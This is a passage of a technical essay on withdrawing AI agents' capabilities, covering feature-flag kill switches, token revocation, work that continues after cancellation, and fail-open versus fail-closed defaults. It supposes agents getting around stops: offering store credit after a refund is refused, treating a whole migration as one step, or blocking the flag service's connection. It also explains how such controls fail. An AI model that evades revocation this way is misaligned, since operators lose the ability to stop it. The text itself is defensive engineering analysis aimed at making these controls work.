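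An administrator can also mark an application as compromised, which counts as a high-risk event and revokes its tokens, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). Administrators need a separate policy to block risky applications from signing in again. Without it, a program that signs in with its own stored credentials could get a new token shortly after losing the old one.

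All three events apply to the agent's whole identity. None of them blocks refunds while leaving order lookups working, so an operator who relied on CAE alone would have to take the entire agent offline to stop it from issuing refunds.

### What carries over to flags

An hour-long token stops working after an hour even if every revocation message fails, whereas a flag's local copy may never expire. But the flag's copy sits beside the enforcement point, where the flag service can overwrite it. A self-contained token stays with its holder, so to revoke it early, the issuer has to get every service to stop accepting it.

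Operators can combine pushed updates with an expiry time on the agent's local copy of the flag. A pushed update stops the agent within seconds if it arrives, and the expiry time limits the harm if it doesn't. Microsoft lets tokens last 28 hours because it can also revoke them by pushed update. For an agent that issues refunds, the expiry time should stay short, since it matters most when a pushed update has failed to arrive.

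The revocation delays that companies accept for people are too long for agents. In 15 minutes of leftover access, an employee might issue a handful of refunds, while the refund agent can issue 45 and an agent making 100 calls a second can make 90,000. Some of the triggers for revoking a person's access also don't apply to agents, because an agent that signs in as software has no password to reset and no phone for a second login step.

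### Several credentials

The refund agent may have separate credentials for the order database, the payment service and email, each from a different issuer. It loses all access only when the last of these credentials stops working. If two are tokens that expire within an hour and the third is a key with no expiry date, the agent keeps some access until somebody deletes the key. The kind of request Parecki proposed would revoke all of a user's tokens at one issuer, but the operator would still have to contact the others.

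An MCP server that the agent uses often has its own credential for the payment service behind it, stored outside the agent's program. Revoking the agent's access to the server leaves that credential valid, and anything else that can reach the server can still use the credential.

A token that names both the agent and the employee who started it lets the operator revoke only the agent's access. If the agent signs in as the employee instead, the payment service receives indistinguishable requests from the two, and the operator may have to cut off the employee to stop the agent.

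### Tokens passed from agent to agent

Revocation is hardest when an agent delegates part of its work and authority to other agents. The agent can ask the issuer for a narrower token for each child agent, which adds a delay but gives the issuer a record of every token. Or it can use a format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, which lets the holder add restrictions to a token and pass it on without contacting the issuer, so the issuer may not know which agents have copies.

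No widely adopted mechanism yet sends a revocation down such a chain promptly. If each copy keeps the original token's identifier, a service can check that identifier against a list of revoked tokens and refuse every copy. But every service on the chain has to receive the list, including those run by other companies, which may use different issuers and may have no agreement to exchange security events.

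Separate issuers can also make expiry less reliable. Suppose the refund agent gets a one-hour token just before 10:00, and the shop revokes it at 10:00. At 10:59 a child agent presents it to a delivery company's issuer, which checks only the signature and expiry time and gives the child a new one-hour token. The child can act until 11:59, almost two hours after the revocation. With k issuers in a row and tokens that last L, the delay can approach k × L. Each issuer can prevent this by never issuing a token that outlasts the authority behind it. Legant does this within its own system by limiting a token's lifetime to the time left on the original grant.

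A child agent may also work for two parents. For example, it may look up orders for both the refund agent and a shipping agent. If the shop revokes the refund agent's authority, the child should keep the permission it has from the shipping agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that records who delegated to whom and revokes single links, so a shared agent keeps its access while at least one independent route to it remains valid. Applying that rule requires an up-to-date record of every link, which the issuer lacks when agents pass tokens on without contacting it.

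## Work already under way when a capability is withdrawn

An agent may still be partway through a task even after every enforcement point has the new flag value and every token has expired. The operator must then either let the work finish or cut it off and disrupt it, a choice long familiar from shared computers. The choice is harder with agents because much of their unfinished work may be in other companies' systems, where the operator can't see or stop it.

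### How far the work has got

*Architectural Requirements for Supporting AI Agents on the Internet* (Park and Siddique, 2026), a proposal to the body that writes many internet standards, would require every agent protocol to define separately what revocation does to proposed, accepted, executing and completed tasks, but leaves the answers to each protocol. The table divides these stages slightly more finely and applies them to one $80 refund at the moment the operator switches refunds off.

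| Phase | Where the refund is | What the switch-off can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The model has requested it, but the enforcement point has not checked it | The refund, because the enforcement point refuses it |
| Queued | It has passed the check and is waiting for a manager's review | The refund, if the software checks the flag again afterwards or somebody empties the queue |
| Executing | The shop has sent the request to the payment company and is waiting for an answer | A second attempt, and the first only if the payment company can cancel it |
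| Prepared | The payment company has set aside the $80 but not paid it | The payment, if the company checks again or releases the money |
| Committed | The customer has the $80 | Only further refunds |
| Disclosed | The agent has also emailed the order details to the wrong customer | Only further emails, if the operator switches those off too |

The shop's software can stop the payment by itself until the request leaves the shop. After that, it needs the payment company's help.

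A refund in the executing phase is hard to handle if the payment company's answer never arrives. Switching refunds off blocks a retry, but the shop still doesn't know whether the first request went through. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends keeping a record of such a request and counting its amount as possibly spent until the service confirms the outcome. If the shop frees the $80 too early, its agents may overspend, and if it never frees the money, they may be unable to issue legitimate refunds.

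Many services can recognise a repeated request by its identifier and ignore it. This works less well with agents, because an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan. If a request for an $80 refund times out, for example, the agent might issue two $40 store credits instead, and the service would treat these as new requests.

After the commit point, the shop can only try to compensate, for instance by asking the customer to return the money. Compensation is a new action that needs its own permission, and the refund agent may not be allowed to charge customers. Compensation cannot undo the email, because the recipient has already read it.

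### Why a cancelled task can still have effects

To end the refund agent's work, an operator would probably cancel its tasks, shut down its program and revoke its token. Zhu and Wang describe a case in which all three succeed and the work still takes effect. At the shop, it could happen like this:

1. At 09:58 the refund agent has the payment company reserve $80. It also puts a message in a queue, asking a separate worker program to complete the payment.
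2. At 10:00 the operator cancels the task, and the task service replies that the cancellation succeeded.
3. The operator revokes the agent's token and confirms that the agent's process has exited.
4. At 10:02 the worker reads the message and turns the reservation into a payment.

The reply to a cancellation request comes from the service that tracks the task. In the Model Context Protocol and in A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, cancelling is a request that the other side tries to carry out. Neither protocol guarantees that the underlying work has stopped, since remote work may already be too far along to stop.

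The process exit shows that one program has ended, but the queue and the reservation are on other computers. Once the agent's token is revoked, services that check it will reject new requests that use it. But the worker has its own token, and the payment company may have checked the agent's token only when making the reservation. Khan tested the stop controls built into six widely used agent frameworks and found that no framework reliably prevented effects after a pause, cancellation or timeout.

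In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) produced similar late effects in three systems that many companies use. Each test held back work that was already authorised, withdrew the permission or emptied the queue, and then let the work continue.

| System | What the test withdrew | Late effects | Remedy | Late effects with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, which runs programs across many computers | Permission to create a settings record | 30 of 30 | Check permission again shortly before saving | 0 of 30 |
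| NATS, which passes messages between programs | The messages in a queue | 30 of 30 | Wait for messages already handed out | 0 of 30 |
| Kafka, which stores streams of records | Permission to write records | 10 of 10 | Block new requests and wait for earlier ones | 0 of 10 |

With the remedies in place, all the legitimate work in these trials still finished. The high counts in the third column show that the systems' own success signals can't rule out late effects, but not how often such effects happen in practice, because the tests created the unlucky timing on purpose. NATS correctly reported no stored or pending messages, but a program had already received one and went on to publish a result.

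Santos-Grueiro at first waited only until every Kafka server had applied the change. A request that had already passed its check could still take effect later, and the gateway receipts in Liu and colleagues' test didn't rule this out either. Ruling out such late effects doesn't require stopping all work. A child agent can keep drafting an apology to a customer, since the draft moves no money.

### Showing that a withdrawn authority has run out

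Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for establishing this across several services, and call the result root-scoped quiescence. A root is an original grant of authority, from which an agent's tokens, tasks and delegated permissions derive. It is quiescent once it can no longer cause new effects, even if some of the programs that used it are still running.

Each root has a version number. Suppose the shop's grant of refund authority is at version 7 when the operator withdraws it:

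1. Retire the authority. A permanent ledger marks version 7 as retired, and from then on nobody can issue or delegate new permissions under it. In the same step, the ledger fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent under version 7. Work that already has permission can still go ahead.
2. Find the work that relies on it. This includes tasks, child agents' tokens, queued messages, timers and reservations.
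3. Install a barrier at each service. Once the payment company has recorded the barrier in its log, it refuses any payment that relies on version 7. Payments it accepted earlier still stand, and it issues a receipt for each. The company only has to know whether a payment came before or after the barrier in its own log, so the services don't need to agree on the time.
4. Account for messages in transit. Every message has a unique number, and each one sent must match exactly one record that the receiver accepted it, that a barrier refused it or that it expired.
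5. Combine the services' signed reports into one of three verdicts: "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell".

If the payment company installs its barrier at 10:01, it will refuse a payment the worker attempts at 10:02. A payment attempted at 10:00:30 would go through, and the shop would learn of it from the company's receipt.

The fourth step is needed because every service can correctly report that it has no work left while a message is still travelling between two of them. Comparing the total numbers of messages sent and received isn't enough, because the totals would still match if one message got lost and another arrived twice.

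The verdict is "stopped" only if every service on the list has its barrier in place and all the old work and messages are accounted for. If any work is known to be live, the verdict is "not stopped", even if other reports are missing. If no work is known to be live but some evidence is missing or contradictory, the verdict is "cannot tell".

### Work that has another authority behind it

The worker in the example may also serve the shop's shipping agent. If so, it should keep the authority it gets from that agent, like any child agent with two parents. But letting it carry on unchanged would be unsafe, because it could continue leftover refund work under the shipping agent's authority.

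Zhu and Wang record, for each piece of work, which authority it is using and which others would be sufficient. Suppose the worker is looking up an address for the refund agent, and the shipping agent's authority would also permit that lookup. If the refund agent's authority is withdrawn, the worker can continue after a new permission check under the shipping authority. The switch must happen in one indivisible step, and the operation must stay the same, so that the worker can't use the switch to do more than before.

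A job that needs both authorities can't continue this way. If the worker is sending a cheaper replacement and refunding the difference, the shipping authority covers only the replacement. Even when the shipping authority is available, the lookup still counts as refund work until the worker switches to it.

### What the tests of the protocol establish

Zhu and Wang tested their protocol on 17 cases. In the central ones, a worker scheduled an effect, acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to carry out the effect anyway:

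| What the controller did | Late effects accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 of 2 |
| Cancelled the task and retired the authority | 1 of 1 |
| Cancelled the task, retired the authority and installed a barrier | 0 of 2 |

In each case, the worker had scheduled the effect before the controller acted, so the difference was due to the barrier. The barrier also worked after a restart and against a second process that had loaded its data before the revocation.

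All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified in advance. A separately written checker accepted all 17 records and rejected all 44 records in which the researchers had planted an error, such as a message sent after the list was fixed. The researchers had recalculated the records' digital fingerprints after each change, so the checker couldn't rely on a mismatched fingerprint to detect the errors.

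These perfect scores show that the program follows its rules. They provide little evidence about real deployments, because the effects were harmless entries in a local file and no outside service was involved. An operator there would need every payment company, queue and other service to install a barrier on request and report on its unfinished work.

The guarantee also covers only registered paths. If a forgotten script can reach the payment company through an unregistered path, the protocol can report "stopped" while the script keeps paying refunds.

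If a registered service offers neither a barrier nor a full list of its pending work, the result is "cannot tell" and may stay that way permanently, because the service looks the same from outside whether or not it is holding a delayed refund.

### Stopping a half-finished database migration

An operator who can stop work at any point still has to decide when to stop it. Suppose a coding agent is copying a million customer addresses from an old database table to a new one, in 100 batches of 10,000. Each batch takes 30 seconds, and the database applies it completely or not at all. When the copying is done, the agent will switch the website to the new table and delete the old one. The operator withdraws the agent's permission to write to the database just as batch 41 begins.

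| Policy | Further addresses copied | Further time | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 | Almost none | 40 complete batches, with the old table still in use |
| Finish the current step | 10,000 | 30 seconds | 41 complete batches, with the old table still in use |
| Finish the task | 600,000 | 30 minutes, plus the switch and the deletion | The new table in use and the old one gone |

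(The figures leave out the time the revocation takes to arrive.)

Stopping at once does little harm here, because the database discards the unfinished batch and the website doesn't use the new table yet. Stopping while the website is switching to the new table would be much worse. If five of its ten servers had already switched, customers' changes of address would end up in different tables depending on which server received them.

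AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026), a draft set of rules for agents' permissions, requires the strict policy everywhere. The system must deny submitted actions that have not run and recheck queued ones. Completed actions stand. The draft requires a revoked permission to be unusable for anything not yet committed at the moment of revocation, but it allows a kill switch up to 60 seconds to reach every enforcement point. These rules are consistent only if the moment of revocation is the end of that period.

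Finishing the current step leaves the work in a more predictable state, but it adds the length of the longest step to the staleness bound. If a revocation takes up to 15 seconds to arrive and a batch takes 30 seconds, the agent could keep writing for up to 45 seconds after the revocation.

The Kafka remedy follows this policy by refusing new writes under the withdrawn permission and waiting for earlier ones to finish, while unrelated writes continue. When the servers' reports were up to date, the wait typically lasted about 19 milliseconds after Kafka had deleted the permission. In a small test installation, the full safeguard reduced writes per second by 15% to 19%, a noticeable slowdown for a busy system.

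The wait also has no upper limit. In 120 trials with a stalled request, the remedy kept waiting until the request finished. An operator who uses this policy for an agent should therefore set a deadline for each step, after which the software stops the work even if the step is unfinished. The software should also decide what counts as a step, because an agent that could decide might treat the whole migration as one step.

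Letting the agent finish its task makes sense when the withdrawal is routine, such as when its project ends that day, but is dangerous when the operator no longer trusts the agent. If the agent has been garbling addresses, letting it work for another half hour ends with it deleting the only correct copy.

The right policy depends on why the operator is withdrawing the capability, which an on/off flag can't indicate. Park and Siddique would require protocols to state whether a revocation blocks only new tasks, also cancels accepted ones, or affects whether anyone can collect the results later. An operator could make part of this distinction with two flags, one that prevents the agent from starting new migrations and one that stops it at the next write.

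After an immediate stop, the agent can no longer write to the database, so a person may have to clean up, or a separate program whose only permission is to remove the half-filled table. The operator can also make deletion a separate capability and keep it off until a person has checked the new table, so that the old addresses are kept under all three policies.

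## What a flag check returns when the flag service is unreachable

Suppose again that the network breaks at 09:55, the operator switches refunds off at 10:00 and the model requests a refund at 10:00:10. The enforcement point has not received the change, but it still gets a value for agent_refunds_enabled, because the common SDKs return one even when they cannot reach the flag service. The value depends on what the SDK has in memory and on a default that a developer wrote into the code, perhaps years earlier.

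### Five situations

The table shows what LaunchDarkly's and ConfigCat's SDKs do according to the two companies' documentation.

| Situation | What the SDK has | What the check returns |
|---|---|---|
| Contact lost after start-up | The last values it received | The last value |
| Cold start (a start with no stored values) | Nothing | The default value |
| Restart from a stored copy | Values saved during an earlier run | The saved value |
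| Unknown flag | Other flags, but not this one | The default value |
| Malformed value or wrong type | A value it cannot use | The default value |

**Contact lost after start-up.** Szoke, in *How ConfigCat SDKs Keep Applications Running During Outages*, gives the example of a program that loses contact with the flag service at 10:01. At 10:04 somebody widens a feature's release from 10% of users to 25%, but the program keeps using 10% until the connection returns at 10:07. In a gradual release, three minutes of old settings does little harm, and the application keeps running. If the change at 10:04 had switched refunds off, the agent would have issued about nine more before the connection returned.

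**Cold start.** A program that starts during the outage has no last value, so its checks return the default while the SDK keeps trying to connect. Checks can also briefly return the default when there is no outage, if the program starts before its first flag values arrive. LaunchDarkly's *SDK Implementation* recommends that server programs wait only one to five seconds for those values and then start anyway. Cold starts are most common in programs that run briefly and often. If the shop launched a new program for each customer conversation, every conversation that began during an outage would use the default.

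**Restart from a stored copy.** To avoid cold starts, an operator can have the SDK save its flags in a database or file. Both "on" and "off" values then survive a restart. If the refund agent's program saved "on" at 09:50 and restarts at 10:05, it will continue to issue refunds. Likewise, a LaunchDarkly relay that starts during an outage has no flags to pass on unless it can read them from such a store.

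If the flag is unknown, the check returns the default every time, even when the network is working, and the switch on the operator's web page has no effect. A developer may have misspelled the flag's name in the code, for example as `agent_refund_enabled`, or a colleague may have deleted the flag while tidying up.

**Malformed value or wrong type.** The flag may contain the text "false" when the code expects a true-or-false value, or one of its rules may refer to an option that doesn't exist. Type mismatches can be harder to notice with numbers. ConfigCat's *NET SDK Reference* warns that if a setting is a decimal and the developer writes the default as 0 instead of 0.0, the check returns the default instead of the setting's value. If a shop set a refund limit of $49.50 but the code gave the default as 500 instead of 500.0, the agent could refund up to $500.

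### Why the check does not report an error

OpenFeature's *Flag Evaluation API*, part of the open standard for feature flags, makes returning the default a rule. Under the standard, a program reads flags through a client, which gets them from a provider, an adapter for a particular flag service. Each check must include a default value:

```
refunds_on = client.getBooleanValue("agent_refunds_enabled", false)
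```

The client must "always return the default value in the event of abnormal execution", such as a network failure. It must never throw an exception, which is an error that interrupts the program unless the code handles it.

The rule follows from the principle that OpenFeature should never disrupt the program that uses it. This makes sense for a recommendations panel, since customers would rather see a page without recommendations than no page. For a permission, though, the rule removes an accidental safeguard. An unhandled exception at 10:00:10 would have interrupted the program before it ran the payment function, although it might also have ended the whole session. Under the rule, the program continues with the default.

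The default can also hide a missing connection. If nobody has set up a provider, OpenFeature uses its built-in "no-op provider", which returns the default for every flag. With a default of true, the refund agent could pass its tests and go into service without ever contacting the flag service. This might not appear in the log. The standard discourages clients from writing log messages during checks, since checks run so often that one missing flag could flood the log.

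In the line of code above, refunds_on is false if the operator has switched refunds off or if the SDK could not obtain a value. The enforcement point refuses the refund in both cases, but in the second case somebody has to repair the connection. A default of true causes more serious confusion, because true can then mean either that the operator permits refunds or that the SDK could not obtain a value.

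### How the flag's wording changes the result

Whether a default of false is cautious depends on the flag's name. It prevents the agent from issuing refunds if the flag is agent_refunds_enabled, but allows them if the flag is agent_refunds_disabled.

| Flag | Default value | Refund when the SDK has no usable value |
|---|---|---|
| agent_refunds_enabled | false | Refused (fail-closed) |
| agent_refunds_enabled | true | Allowed (fail-open) |
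| agent_refunds_disabled | false | Allowed (fail-open) |
| agent_refunds_disabled | true | Refused (fail-closed) |

In some products, a flag's wording alone determines whether a capability stays on when the flag service is unreachable. Statsig's on/off flags return false whenever the SDK has no information, so a flag named kill_refunds, an easy name to choose for a kill switch, would leave refunds running.

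Developers may also copy a default from an example. In Datadog's sample code for a kill switch, true means the feature is on, and true is also the default, so the feature stays on if the check fails. A shop may want this for its recommendations panel, but a developer who copied the line for refunds would get a fail-open check, perhaps without having considered whether refunds should fail open.

The default is part of the program, so an operator can't change it from the flag service's web page during an outage. Szoke recommends testing the default beforehand by blocking access to the service and starting the program with an empty cache. A test that only cuts the connection of a running program won't reveal a bad default, because the SDK will keep using the last values it received.

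### How one fleet can split

During an outage, LaunchDarkly SDKs that were already connected keep the last flag values they received, while newly started ones return the default, so agents running the same code can behave differently.

Suppose the shop runs 100 instances of the refund agent, each in its own program with no stored copy of the flags. The flag is agent_refunds_enabled. The network breaks at 09:55, and by 10:15 the shop's servers have restarted 40 of the programs for unrelated reasons.

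| Last value before the outage | Default value | 60 agents still running | 40 restarted agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | false | Issue refunds | Refuse |
| on | true | Issue refunds | Issue refunds |
| off | false | Refuse | Refuse |
| off | true | Refuse | Issue refunds |

In the top row, customers get different answers depending on which copy serves them. If the operator switches refunds off at 10:00, the 60 agents still running keep issuing three refunds a second in total.

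The bottom row is worse because the operator had already switched refunds off and every agent had received the change. Restarting 40 programs undid the revocation, and those agents now issue two refunds a second. Engineers often restart programs that misbehave, so an outage is a likely time for this to happen.

If the default is false, an operator who cannot reach the agents through the flag service can restart the agents' programs as an emergency stop. The programs will then refuse refunds until they reconnect, unless they reload a stored "on" value.

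Agents that started at the same time can also get different results from the same flag check. flagd, an open-source flag service from the OpenFeature project, offers two ways to check flags over a network. In one, the program downloads the flag rules and applies them itself, and it keeps using them after losing contact. In the other, the program asks flagd for each value and saves some of the answers. Unless configured otherwise, it deletes the saved answers five seconds after losing contact, and its checks then return the default value. Two refund agents that lost contact at 09:55:00, one using each method, could therefore get different results starting at 09:55:05.

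### What the detailed result adds

SDKs usually offer a second kind of check that returns details along with the value. In OpenFeature, these details can include a reason, which describes how the SDK arrived at the value, and an error code if something went wrong. The table uses terms from OpenFeature's *Types and Data Structures* and LaunchDarkly's documentation.

| What happened | OpenFeature | LaunchDarkly |
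|---|---|---|
| The operator turned the flag off | DISABLED | OFF |
| The value comes from an old copy | STALE or CACHED | No special reason |
| Cold start | ERROR, with PROVIDER_NOT_READY | ERROR, with CLIENT_NOT_READY |
| Unknown flag | ERROR, with FLAG_NOT_FOUND | ERROR, with FLAG_NOT_FOUND |
| Wrong type | ERROR, with TYPE_MISMATCH | ERROR, with WRONG_TYPE |
| Malformed flag | ERROR, with PARSE_ERROR | ERROR, with MALFORMED_FLAG |

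The program can use the error code or the reason to distinguish a refusal by the operator from a failed check. The error code is safer to test, because OpenFeature requires one after abnormal execution but only recommends that the reason indicate an error.

Some of the reasons are easy to misread. According to Cloudflare's *Evaluation reasons and error codes*, a disabled flag returns its "default variant", a value that the operator chose in the flag service. If that value is true, refunds stay on after the operator disables the flag. The reason DEFAULT means that none of the flag's rules applied, so the service returned the default variant. If the check fails and returns the default value in the code, Cloudflare reports ERROR instead. A program should therefore use the value, not the reason, to decide between "allowed" and "revoked".

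### Provider states

The detailed result describes one check. OpenFeature also gives the provider a state, which the program can read at any time:

| State | Meaning | What a check returns |
|---|---|---|
| NOT_READY | The provider has not started up | The default value |
| READY | The provider can reliably supply values | The value it has |
| STALE | Its saved values may be out of date | Usually the last value |
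| ERROR | It cannot reliably supply values | The last value or the default, depending on the provider |
| FATAL | It has failed and cannot recover | The default value |

(Programs such as mobile apps and web pages can have a sixth state, RECONCILING, while they update their flags for a new user.)

OpenFeature's *Provider*, the current rules for these adapters, requires a provider that has not started up or cannot recover to report an error, and the client then returns the default. The client does not always return the default when a provider is in the ERROR state, however. When flagd's provider applies downloaded flag rules itself, it moves from STALE to ERROR after five seconds without contact, but it still returns the old value and gives STALE as the reason.

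A running agent can switch from a flag's last value to its default if the agent's flag adapter enters the FATAL state. Quarkiverse's *flagd Provider* describes an adapter for Java programs that enters this state, and stops trying to reconnect, if the flag service rejects its credentials. An operator might switch refunds off and then, as a further precaution, revoke the agent's access to the flag service. If the refund flag defaults to true, revoking access could switch refunds back on.

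A value may be out of date even when the state is READY. If a stream stops sending messages without an error, Quarkiverse's adapter can stay READY for ten minutes by default before it closes the stream.

The program therefore also needs to know how old its copy of the flags is. ConfigCat includes the time of the last download in its detailed result. LaunchDarkly's detailed result doesn't include this time, and it gives the same reason for an old "on" as for a new one. Some LaunchDarkly SDKs report the state of the connection separately, for example as "valid" or "interrupted".

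### A gate with three answers

With these details, an enforcement point can use a gate that returns "allowed", "revoked" or "cannot verify":

```
function refund_permission():
    result = get_details("agent_refunds_enabled", default = false)

    if result has an error code:
        return "cannot verify"

    if result.value is false:
        return "revoked"

    if time since last contact with flag service > MAX_AGE:
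        return "cannot verify"

    return "allowed"
```

MAX_AGE is the longest time the operator is willing to rely on an old "on". If the SDK uses a relay, that time starts at the relay's last contact.

The gate checks for an error code first because a value that comes with one is only the default. The default therefore no longer affects the answer, and neither does the flag's wording, as long as the gate interprets it correctly. The gate then tests for "off" before age, so an old "off" still counts as revoked. If it tested age first, an old "off" would become "cannot verify", and an operator who lets agents continue in that case would undo the revocation.

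The gate can still return a wrong answer when the no-op provider is in use, because the standard doesn't require that provider to report an error. The program can detect the no-op provider at start-up by checking the provider's name, which OpenFeature makes available. If an SDK offers no detailed result, a program can check the flag twice, once with each default. If the two results differ, at least one of them is probably a default, and the gate should return "cannot verify".

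The operator, not the gate, decides what the enforcement point does after a "cannot verify" result, and can set the rule separately for each capability. For example, the operator may want it to refuse refunds but allow order lookups.

### What to tell the agent

A refusal from the gate is of little use if the software around the model reports every refusal as "tool call failed". tianpan.co's *The Revoked Tool Your Agent Kept Calling* gives the example of a customer who removes an agent's connection to the payment company Stripe. The agent still tries to use the connection because its list of tools is out of date. An authorization check correctly refuses, but the software treats the refusal as a brief network fault and retries three times. The customer then finds three unauthorized attempts in Stripe's records, from a company whose access they thought they had removed.

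Retrying is sensible after a network fault, which may pass in seconds. It is pointless after a revocation, and the essay argues that it is also worse than the original call, because the software has by then received the refusal. The remedy is to give the two kinds of refusal different names and handle them differently. For the refund agent, assuming that the operator wants refunds refused when the gate cannot verify permission, the responses could be:

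| Gate's answer | What the software does | Message to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Requests the payment | The payment company's result |
| Revoked | Refuses, logs the attempt and does not retry | "The operator has switched refunds off. No refund was made. Do not try again or offer store credit instead. Tell the customer, and pass the case to a person." |
| Cannot verify | Repeats the check a few times, then refuses | "Permission to issue refunds could not be checked. No refund was made. Do not promise one. Tell the customer that refunds are temporarily unavailable, and pass the case to a person." |

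The revocation message mentions store credit because a model may look for another way to reach its goal. The software checks permission before it contacts the payment company, so both refusals state that no refund was made.

The software should repeat the check itself rather than have the model try again, because each new attempt by the model takes time and may change the request. The SDK reconnects in the background, so a few checks over several seconds are enough to get past a short interruption.

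Repeating the check helps only with temporary faults, such as a program that is still starting up, and not with lasting ones, such as a misspelled flag name. After FLAG_NOT_FOUND, TYPE_MISMATCH, PARSE_ERROR or PROVIDER_FATAL, the software should refuse at once and alert an engineer. It can send the agent the same message as in an outage, but should leave out "temporarily", because refunds won't work again until somebody fixes the fault.

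## Whether an agent should be refused or allowed when permission cannot be checked

When the gate returns "cannot verify", the operator's rule must determine what happens next. In the 09:55 outage, the enforcement point can either refuse the refund at 10:00:10 or pay it based on the earlier "on" value.

The gate treats an old "off" value as revoked, so an old value leaves the choice between refusing and allowing open only if it is "on". Letting the agent continue therefore usually means failing static, which is relying on the last known value. Failing open, which is allowing the action by default, matters only when the program has no earlier value, as after a cold start.

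### The case for refusing

The argument for refusing has three premises:

1. People notice a wrongful refusal, but they may not notice a wrongful permission.
2. Nobody can undo some of the things that agents do.
3. Someone who gains from the agent's continued access may be able to cause the outage.

If these hold, a wrongful permission is the worse mistake, and an enforcement point that cannot check permission should refuse.

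### Whether anyone notices the mistake

The first premise comes from the principle of fail-safe defaults, which E. Glaser suggested in 1965 and became a standard rule of computer security in the 1970s. A system that follows this principle denies access unless a listed condition permits it. AWS's gateway for tool calls works this way.

The principle is about mistakes in the rules. Suppose a programmer forgets to include the refund tool. If the rules list what agents may do, the agent can't issue refunds, a customer complains, and somebody corrects the rules that day. With a list of what agents may not do, the agent can issue refunds that nobody meant to allow, and the mistake can last for months because everything appears to work.

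The principle was originally about permission rules and design mistakes, and applying it to outages extends it to a different situation. When a rule has been forgotten, nobody ever decided to allow refunds, but in an outage the operator did decide to allow them, and the program has the "on" from 09:55 as evidence. The principle supports a refusal only if a permission stops counting once nobody can confirm it, which is how leases work but not ordinary feature flags.

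When an agent allows an action because a check failed, the user may not notice the failure. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of the code in agent programs, describes an optional safety check in a coding agent. Before a tool call runs, a model compares it with a set of security rules and replies "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". If the request to the model fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the code treats the answer as "allow". Five of the six paths through this code allow the call. Two later safeguards would refuse the call after an error, but they are never triggered because the check has already turned the error into an ordinary "allow". To the user, the agent seems to be working normally.

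Those who favour continuing can reply that a program that detects an outage can alert somebody and mark every action it takes on an old permission. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proposes the category "unevaluated" for actions on which the system reached no verdict, since counting them as either compliant or violations would misstate the agent's reliability. If the connection came back at 10:30, the shop's staff could go through the marked refunds and find the 90 that went out after the operator's click, but the customers would already have the money.

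Wrongful refusals can also go unnoticed. A clerk who can't issue a refund tells a manager, but an unattended agent may skip the refund and close the case, and the customer may never complain. The software at the enforcement point should therefore alert a person itself whenever it refuses an action because it can't reach the flag service.

### Whether anyone can undo the action

If the enforcement point refuses a legitimate refund at 10:00:10 and the connection returns at 10:30, the customer gets the $80 half an hour late. If it wrongly lets a coding agent delete the only correct copy of the shop's customer addresses, no later message can restore them. The second premise depends on this difference.

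Marking and reviewing an action offers no protection if nobody can undo it, so such an action can only be guarded against by refusing it in advance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* distinguishes refusing an action before it runs from letting it run and withholding the result. Some monitoring tools can only withhold the result, which may keep the agent from reading a confidential file but does not restore a deleted table.

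Refusing an action can also have irreversible effects. Suppose a customer asks at 10:00 to cancel an order that leaves the warehouse at 10:15. If the agent can't cancel it until 10:30, the parcel will already have left. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes software for supervising robots. In its design, the robot halts by default if that software fails, but the paper notes that halting may cause failures when timing is critical.

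Deferring the action avoids part of this conflict. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents, defers or denies an agent's actions, depending on the settings, when the agent loses contact with the component that grants permission. It never treats the lack of a reply as permission. The shop's agent could tell the customer that the refund is pending, and the software could check the flag again when the connection returns, before paying the refund. This removes most of the harm of refusing refunds, but it doesn't help the customer whose parcel leaves at 10:15.

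The second premise is therefore true of only some capabilities, so an operator has to compare the lasting harm from wrongly allowing an action with the lasting harm from wrongly refusing one.

### Whether someone can cause the outage

The third premise has applied to web browsers for more than a decade. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed document in which a certificate authority confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to that web address. If a thief copies the bank's secret key, they can impersonate the bank until the certificate expires, so the bank asks the authority to revoke the certificate. Browsers used to check for revocation by asking the authority's server through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

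When the revocation server doesn't answer, a browser can reject the certificate, which is called hard-fail, or accept it, which is called soft-fail. Browsers generally chose soft-fail. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, gives the reasons in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Connections to the servers fail at random. Hotel networks often block them until the guest has logged in, although the login page itself may need a certificate. If every browser used hard-fail, an attacker could take down many websites by taking down one authority's server.

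But soft-fail allows this attack:

1. A thief who has the bank's old key sets up a fake WiFi network in a café.
2. A customer's browser connects to the thief's copy of the bank's website and receives the revoked certificate.
3. The browser asks the authority whether the certificate is still good, and the thief's network drops the question.
4. The browser gets no answer and accepts the certificate.

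Langley's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012) compares soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Such a check may work 99% of the time and still be useless, because an attacker can make it fail.

Kirk Hall made the best defence of soft-fail in 2017, on the mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules. He argued that even if 10% of queries got no timely answer, users would be much safer if browsers acted on a "revoked" reply in the other 90%. In *Certificate lifetimes*, Markham (2017) replied for Mozilla, which makes Firefox, by quoting the seat-belt line.

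The two sides assume different reasons for the missing answers. Soft-fail catches nine revoked certificates in ten if answers go missing at random, but none if the attacker blocks them. Langley accepts soft-fail where the attacker probably can't block the check. For example, someone who emails a victim a malicious program signed with a stolen key usually can't control the victim's connection, so the check still makes the attack much harder.

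For an agent, the premise therefore depends on who can interfere with the connection between the flag service and the enforcement point. An intruder on the agent's machine can block it with a firewall rule like the one in Liu and colleagues' test, and a coding agent allowed to change its machine's network settings could also block it, perhaps by accident. A customer who makes false claims to get refunds usually can't interfere with it. Putting the enforcement point on a separate gateway helps, because a person or program that controls only the agent's machine can't cut the gateway's connection to the flag service.

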